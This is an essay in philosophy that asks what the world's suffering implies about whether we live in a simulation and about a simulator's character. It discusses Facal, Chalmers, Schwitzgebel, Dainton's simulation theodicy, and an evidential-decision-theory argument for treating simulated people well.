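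Controlling bodies won't do every job that unpleasant feelings do. Nesse and Schulkin think that low mood helps people give up on goals they can't reach, and that the pain of exclusion helps them stay in a group. In a painless world, a person in a hopeless love affair would have to lose enthusiasm until something else attracted him more. That might work better than low mood, since Nesse and Schulkin point out that many people keep pursuing unreachable goals as they become more depressed.

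## What the suffering in our own world shows about a possible simulator

If we live in a simulation, its maker, the simulator, either put famine, plague and childhood cancer into our world or let them happen. A simulator with even modest control over the world could have left them out. Some people conclude that we probably don't live in a simulation, because anyone able to run one would be too kind to run one like this. Others conclude that if we do live in one, the simulator isn't good.

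Neither conclusion implies the other. Someone who thinks advanced civilisations are often cruel will see no reason to rule out a simulation, but will expect this world's simulator to be cruel too. Someone who thinks simulators might have a good excuse for our suffering will reject both conclusions.

### Whether suffering shows that we aren't simulated

Pearce thinks our descendants will never simulate their ancestors' minds. On HedWeb, he calls the existence of suffering "strong presumptive evidence" for this, because he expects our descendants to be too empathetic to re-create it. Some people reply that we can't know what such advanced beings would want. Pearce answers that the idea of ancestor simulations appeals to humans of the early twenty-first century. If we know nothing about our descendants' aims, we have no reason to expect them to run these simulations rather than do any of the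 countless other things they could do.

That answer is weaker because simulations can serve more than one aim. Chalmers points out in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024) that people already run them for science, engineering and prediction. Even a civilisation with very strange aims might want to predict things.

Pearce's conclusion also applies only to our own descendants. Turchin and colleagues point out that aliens might simulate us. A civilisation that had found no others might simulate thousands of possible ones to learn how often they survive. It could do this however kind our descendants were.

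Facal offers a broader argument, which is meant to apply to any simulators:

1. Only a civilisation whose members cooperate could build a simulation on this scale.
2. Cooperation makes a civilisation benevolent and widens its moral concern, probably far enough to include simulated people who can feel.
3. Simulators with such wide concern would probably not inflict widespread suffering.
4. Our world contains widespread suffering, so it probably isn't a simulation.

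Facal argues mostly for the second step. He reasons that malevolent beings couldn't work together for long, so a cooperative species has to evolve some concern for others, along with habits such as returning favours and caring about reputation. As groups grow, they split into smaller ones that still belong to the same tribe, and their members keep treating one another well. Facal thinks human history fits this pattern. Over the past few centuries, many countries have abolished slavery and judicial torture and given women the vote, and animals have gained some legal protection. An older civilisation would have had more time to extend its concern.

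Kindness toward partners is weak evidence of kindness toward simulated people. We have reason to be decent to people who can help us or retaliate, but simulated people could do neither. Humans have become kinder to one another while building factory farms, which take far more cooperation than the small farms they replaced. Facal's historical evidence also comes from a single species. The simulator may not belong to a cooperative species. Chalmers finds it quite plausible that any simulator of our world would be an AI, and an AI that had always run everything itself might never have needed anyone's goodwill.

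### Facal's replies to objections

One objection is that even a kind civilisation might contain one cruel person who runs a world like ours. Facal replies that one person probably wouldn't have the resources to simulate a whole universe. But if planet-sized computers like those Bostrom describes were common, a cruel person might be able to simulate all of human history in a moment on one of them. Simulating every atom in every galaxy would take far more computing power, but the simulator wouldn't need to do that.

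Perhaps the simulators couldn't intervene after starting our world, or a thousand of our years pass in one of their seconds and they haven't noticed our suffering yet. Facal thinks kind simulators would have built in an automatic stop, which would halt the world if the suffering became unbearable. He concedes that we may not have reached the limit. But if the Black Death and the Holocaust didn't reach it, it is hard to believe that kind simulators chose that limit.

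The simulators might also have learned something from our world that prevented even greater suffering in theirs. Facal admits he has no definitive answer to this, but suggests they could have simulated inhabitants who felt nothing.

He replies to all these objections that each one adds a detail to the claim that we are simulated, such as a lone criminal or an emergency outside the simulation, and so makes the claim less likely. He thinks it much more likely that nobody is simulating us.

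To find the probability that we are simulated, we have to add together the probabilities for every kind of simulator, including the lone criminal, the desperate scientists and the inattentive owner. The total is therefore higher than the probability for the criminal alone. If Facal is right about kind simulators, he can leave them out. How much that lowers the total depends on how many simulations the others would run, and he says he can't put a figure on the reduction.

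### How rare simulations would have to be

Facal quotes some figures from Chalmers's book *Reality+* that let us estimate how much restraint his argument needs. Chalmers supposes that one in ten unsimulated populations eventually creates a thousand simulated ones, each about as large as itself. If *f* is the fraction of unsimulated populations that do this, the number of simulated people for each unsimulated person is

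$$f \times 1{,}000$$

We can test Facal's argument by letting *f* be the fraction of populations that simulate worlds with suffering like ours, and seeing what happens as more of them abstain. For simplicity, suppose that every unsimulated population goes through a stage like ours. If *f* is one in ten, simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by 100 to 1.

| Populations that run worlds like ours | Simulated to unsimulated people | Chance that we are simulated |
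|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |

If nine out of ten of the populations that would otherwise have run such worlds abstained out of kindness, we would still very probably be simulated. Even if 99 out of 100 abstained, the chance would be 50 per cent. We can be confident that we aren't simulated only if almost all of them abstain, and the share has to be even higher if each of the others runs a million worlds instead of a thousand.

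Almost all civilisations might choose not to create worlds like ours for the same reason: if there is a decisive moral argument against doing so, any sufficiently thoughtful civilisation might discover it. The chance we assign to being simulated then depends on how confident we are that they would all be persuaded. Someone who thinks this is as likely as not, and otherwise accepts Chalmers's figures, should put that chance at about 50 per cent.

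Bostrom's point about enforcement is a problem for Facal too. A reader of Philosophy Bear suggested that the world contains evils because it isn't a simulation, since any civilisation able to simulate us would refuse to. Philosophy Bear replied that a few rogue individuals or nations could soon create more simulated people than there are real ones.

### Who would run the worlds that contain suffering

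Turchin and colleagues point out a selection effect. If benevolent makers refuse to create worlds with suffering, then other makers run all the worlds that contain suffering. Our world contains plenty, so our simulator, if we have one, is probably more or less indifferent to us. They add that if benevolent makers abstain, the chance that we are simulated might fall only from 99.999 to 99.9 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, but even that small drop would require about 99 in every 100 simulations to disappear.

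Even if Facal is right that advanced civilisations are nearly always kind, it doesn't follow that a simulator of a world like ours would be, because kind civilisations may choose not to simulate such worlds. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations could do so. The 990 kind ones abstain, and the ten unkind ones run 1,000 worlds each. There are then 10,000 simulated populations, all with unkind makers, and only 1,000 unsimulated ones.

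But the example assumes that no kind civilisation has a good reason to run such a world. If just ten of the 990 thought they had one, and each also ran 1,000 worlds, half of the simulated populations would have a well-meaning maker. The selection effect is strongest if good reasons for including our kind of suffering are extremely rare. I think they are, because the most plausible reasons for including pain justify much less of it than we have.

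### Schwitzgebel and Chalmers on the simulator's character

*Let's hope we're not living in a simulation* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) puts the chance that we are simulated at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, far below the 25 per cent or more that Schwitzgebel attributes to Chalmers. He thinks even the lower estimate is high enough to worry about, because the simulator would have to be unable or unwilling to prevent our suffering.

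Schwitzgebel finds a helpless simulator pitiful. It might have started the simulation, hoped for the best and then watched in horror as children died of cancer. But in his view, a simulator that couldn't even give Hitler a heart attack, which nobody would have recognised as a miracle, has made a terrible design mistake. He thinks it more likely that anyone able to create the world could also adjust it, but prefers not to. The simulator might be a teenager who enjoys our wars, a scientist who regards us as laboratory animals, or an artist whose masterpiece requires the Holocaust.

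A believer could reply that this is the best possible world, or that each person suffers only what gives them the best chance to flourish. Schwitzgebel accepts that either reply might be reasonable for someone who already knew for certain that the creator was perfectly good. But nobody who looked at the world without assuming that the creator is perfectly good would conclude that a child starves to death because it is best for her.

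A third possibility is that the simulator doesn't know we are suffering. It might share Pearce's view that digital minds feel nothing, and so see our plagues much as we see deaths in a video game. Such a simulator would be reckless, though not cruel, if it could have known that it might be wrong. Ignorance is a less plausible excuse for a superintelligence, which would know how uncertain the question was.

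The seriousness of the charge also depends on how much of our history happened. Schwitzgebel thinks a simulation might contain only one city, or might have begun recently with false records of an earlier past. If our world began last year, the simulator would be responsible for our memories of the Holocaust but not for the Holocaust itself. Chalmers doubts that a simulator could produce such detailed memories and records without simulating most of the events and people involved. He adds that we are more likely to be in a large simulation because large ones hold far more people. One simulation of a billion people holds a thousand times as many as a million simulations of one person each. He still allows at least a one-in-ten chance that, if we are simulated, our world is a small one. Even in a small or recent simulation, though, anyone in pain now knows that the simulator has permitted that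 pain.

Chalmers replies that Schwitzgebel has restated the problem of evil, which arises for any creator, not just a simulator. The traditional answers, such as that the world contains enough good to outweigh the evil, are about as convincing for a simulator as they are for God. He suspects that any creator of our world is "at best morally imperfect".

Schwitzgebel and Chalmers largely agree about the simulator's character, but they disagree about whether we should hope that there isn't one. Schwitzgebel thinks a simulator would make the world worse, just as it is worse for a child to die through murder or neglect than in an accident nobody could foresee. He argues that our creators would owe us benevolence because they were responsible for our existence, and that they would have failed to provide it. Chalmers answers that we already know how much suffering there is, and he isn't sure that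 an imperfect creator would make things worse *for us*. We might worry more that the world would suddenly end, but we could also hope more for an afterlife.

I think both points are right as far as they go. A fever is no more painful because someone could have prevented it, but a patient who learned that someone had watched and done nothing would also have a grievance. Chalmers's hope for an afterlife seems weaker. A simulator that hasn't cured a single plague seems unlikely to provide an afterlife, although we couldn't observe one if it did.

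### Blaming simulators instead of God

Some philosophers of religion think a bad simulator might explain how a good God could allow the suffering in our world. The free-will defence covers the harm that free creatures do, but it doesn't seem to cover diseases and earthquakes. Dainton suggests in *Natural evil* that free creatures cause those too. In his account, God made an original universe with little or no natural evil and left its inhabitants free, and some of them misused their freedom by creating our world as a simulation. On this view, known as the simulation solution, our world contains disease because its designers chose to include it, just as the designers of the Grand Theft Auto video games chose to include violence.

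Dainton's solution doesn't require digital minds to be conscious. Our experiences could belong to biological brains that a computer feeds false sensations. Or we could live on a real planet that advanced engineers built and stocked with people, like a larger version of the artificial town in *The Truman Show*. The solution could therefore work even if Pearce is right to doubt that computers can be conscious.

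The simulation solution resembles two older theodicies, which blame natural evil on human sin or on demons. In *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, Crummett (2020) argues that it avoids some of their problems. Animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before there were humans to sin, but simulators could have existed before our first animals. Crummett also considers the theory that demons and angels fought over the laws of nature and neither side won. He argues that it would be astonishing if that struggle had left laws so precisely suited to life, since two people fighting over a radio with twelve dials would almost certainly end up with static. Simulators could have designed our laws without a fight. Crummett takes no position on whether the solution succeeds overall.

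Dainton also claims that natural evil should make some people *more* confident that they are simulated. Someone who is certain that a good God exists, and can't otherwise explain natural evil, should conclude that God probably didn't make this world directly. Facal thinks that Dainton and his allies may be reasoning backwards, since we are much surer that suffering exists than that we live in a simulation. But Dainton doesn't doubt that suffering exists, and he and Facal reach opposite conclusions because they start from different assumptions. Facal assumes that simulators would probably be kind, which makes suffering evidence against their existence. For Dainton's believer, who is certain that God is kind, suffering is evidence that God left the making of this world to someone less kind. Someone who makes neither assumption can learn much less from suffering about whether we are simulated.

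The main objection to the simulation solution is that God would still be allowing the suffering, and that a benevolent God would never have made a universe in which people could build worlds full of tortured minds. Dainton replies that our own laws of nature already permit weapons that cause enormous suffering, and that most simulated worlds might be pleasant. This shows at most that allowing a simulated plague is no harder to excuse than allowing Hiroshima. Since freedom doesn't require unlimited power to do harm, God could have let people design worlds without letting them give cancer to a child, who gains nothing from their freedom.

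David Kyle Johnson concluded in 2011 that the simulation hypothesis was the best explanation of natural evil available to believers, but that many would find it unpalatable because programmers, rather than God, would most likely have made our universe. Dainton says that believers could still trust their scriptures, except for passages that involve natural evils, if similar events had also happened in the original universe. But in the Bible, those passages include the plagues of Egypt, Job's sores and the healing of lepers.

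*The Omission Theodicy*, a draft paper from 2025, raises two more objections to the simulation solution. If we are simulated, we can't trust our beliefs about the past or the future. Simulators curious about the invention of gunpowder might have started our world at that point, and those studying the early twenty-first century might switch it off in 2030. We might also be many levels removed from anything God made, since simulated civilisations could run simulations of their own. These are good reasons for a believer to hope that the simulation solution is false, but they aren't evidence that it is.

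The paper proposes that free beings could have prevented natural evil and wrongly failed to. In one version, God appoints angels to steer evolution away from pain, but they abandon the job. In another, aliens who feel only different degrees of pleasure discover pain in a laboratory. They realise that life on other planets may evolve to suffer, and they could travel there to prevent it, but they decide that this would be too great a burden. Neither version requires free beings to cause earthquakes, so the proposal is compatible with geological explanations of them.

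Like Dainton, the paper has to explain why anyone's freedom is worth so much agony. One suggestion is that if the angels had done their duty, our friendship with them would have been slightly better at every moment of an endless afterlife, and that this endless gain could outweigh any finite risk. This reasoning is hard to trust because it would also allow God to risk any finite horror for a slightly more pleasant eternity.

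The paper makes a better point about how suffering is distributed. Under a good government, suffering might fall mainly on criminals as punishment, and under an evil one, mainly on the disloyal. Under a negligent government, it falls on whoever happens to live near a flood or carry a harmful gene. Suffering in our world seems to follow this last pattern, so if we have a simulator, it is more likely to be neglecting us than tormenting us. However, we would see the same pattern if nobody were running our world, so we can't use it to tell whether we have a negligent simulator or none.

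### A selfish reason to treat simulated people well

Philosophy Bear thinks our own behavior gives us some evidence about our simulators. His argument relies on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would give you reason to expect the best outcome, whether or not it causes that outcome. Our simulators, if we have any, may be descendants of people like us and share most of our values. If we mistreat the people we simulate, that is evidence that beings with our values do the same, and therefore that our simulators will mistreat us.

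Turchin and colleagues describe a similar case from the philosopher Preston Greene. A woman simulates her own past and decides to shut the simulation down if its inhabitants start running their own. But she is probably in such a simulation already, so the same rule would probably end her own life.

How strong this reason is depends on how much our simulators resemble us. Suppose we think there is a 40 per cent chance that they would do as we do, and that otherwise there is a 30 per cent chance that they treat people well. Let *W* mean that they treat us well. If we are simulated, the chance of *W* is then

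$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.58 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$$

depending on whether we treat our own simulated people well or badly. The difference between the two is 40 percentage points, which is exactly the chance that our simulators would do as we do.

Causal decision theorists, who recommend the action that will bring about the best results, object that our simulators have already decided how to treat us, and nothing we do to other simulated people will change that. Suppose a gene caused both heart disease and a love of coffee. Wanting a cup would be evidence that you had the gene, but refusing it wouldn't change your genes. Evidential decision theorists can reply that simulators who share our values may be working through the same decision in the same way, so our choice would be much more closely connected to theirs than drinking coffee is to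 the gene.

Another difficulty is that we already know a lot about how any simulator has treated us. Suppose humanity resolves never to create a world with plague. Simulators who would do the same wouldn't have created our world, which has plague. Our resolution is therefore evidence that we aren't simulated or that our simulators are unlike us, not that they are being kind to us. The selection effect makes this worse, because if kind civilisations abstain, the kinder we are, the less likely our simulators are to resemble us.

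Philosophy Bear's argument works best for things we can't yet observe, such as whether our simulators will switch us off or give us an afterlife. If we one day simulated people, refused to delete them and gave a second life to those who died young, we would have slightly more reason to expect the same for ourselves. The people we simulated would have much more at stake in those choices than we would.
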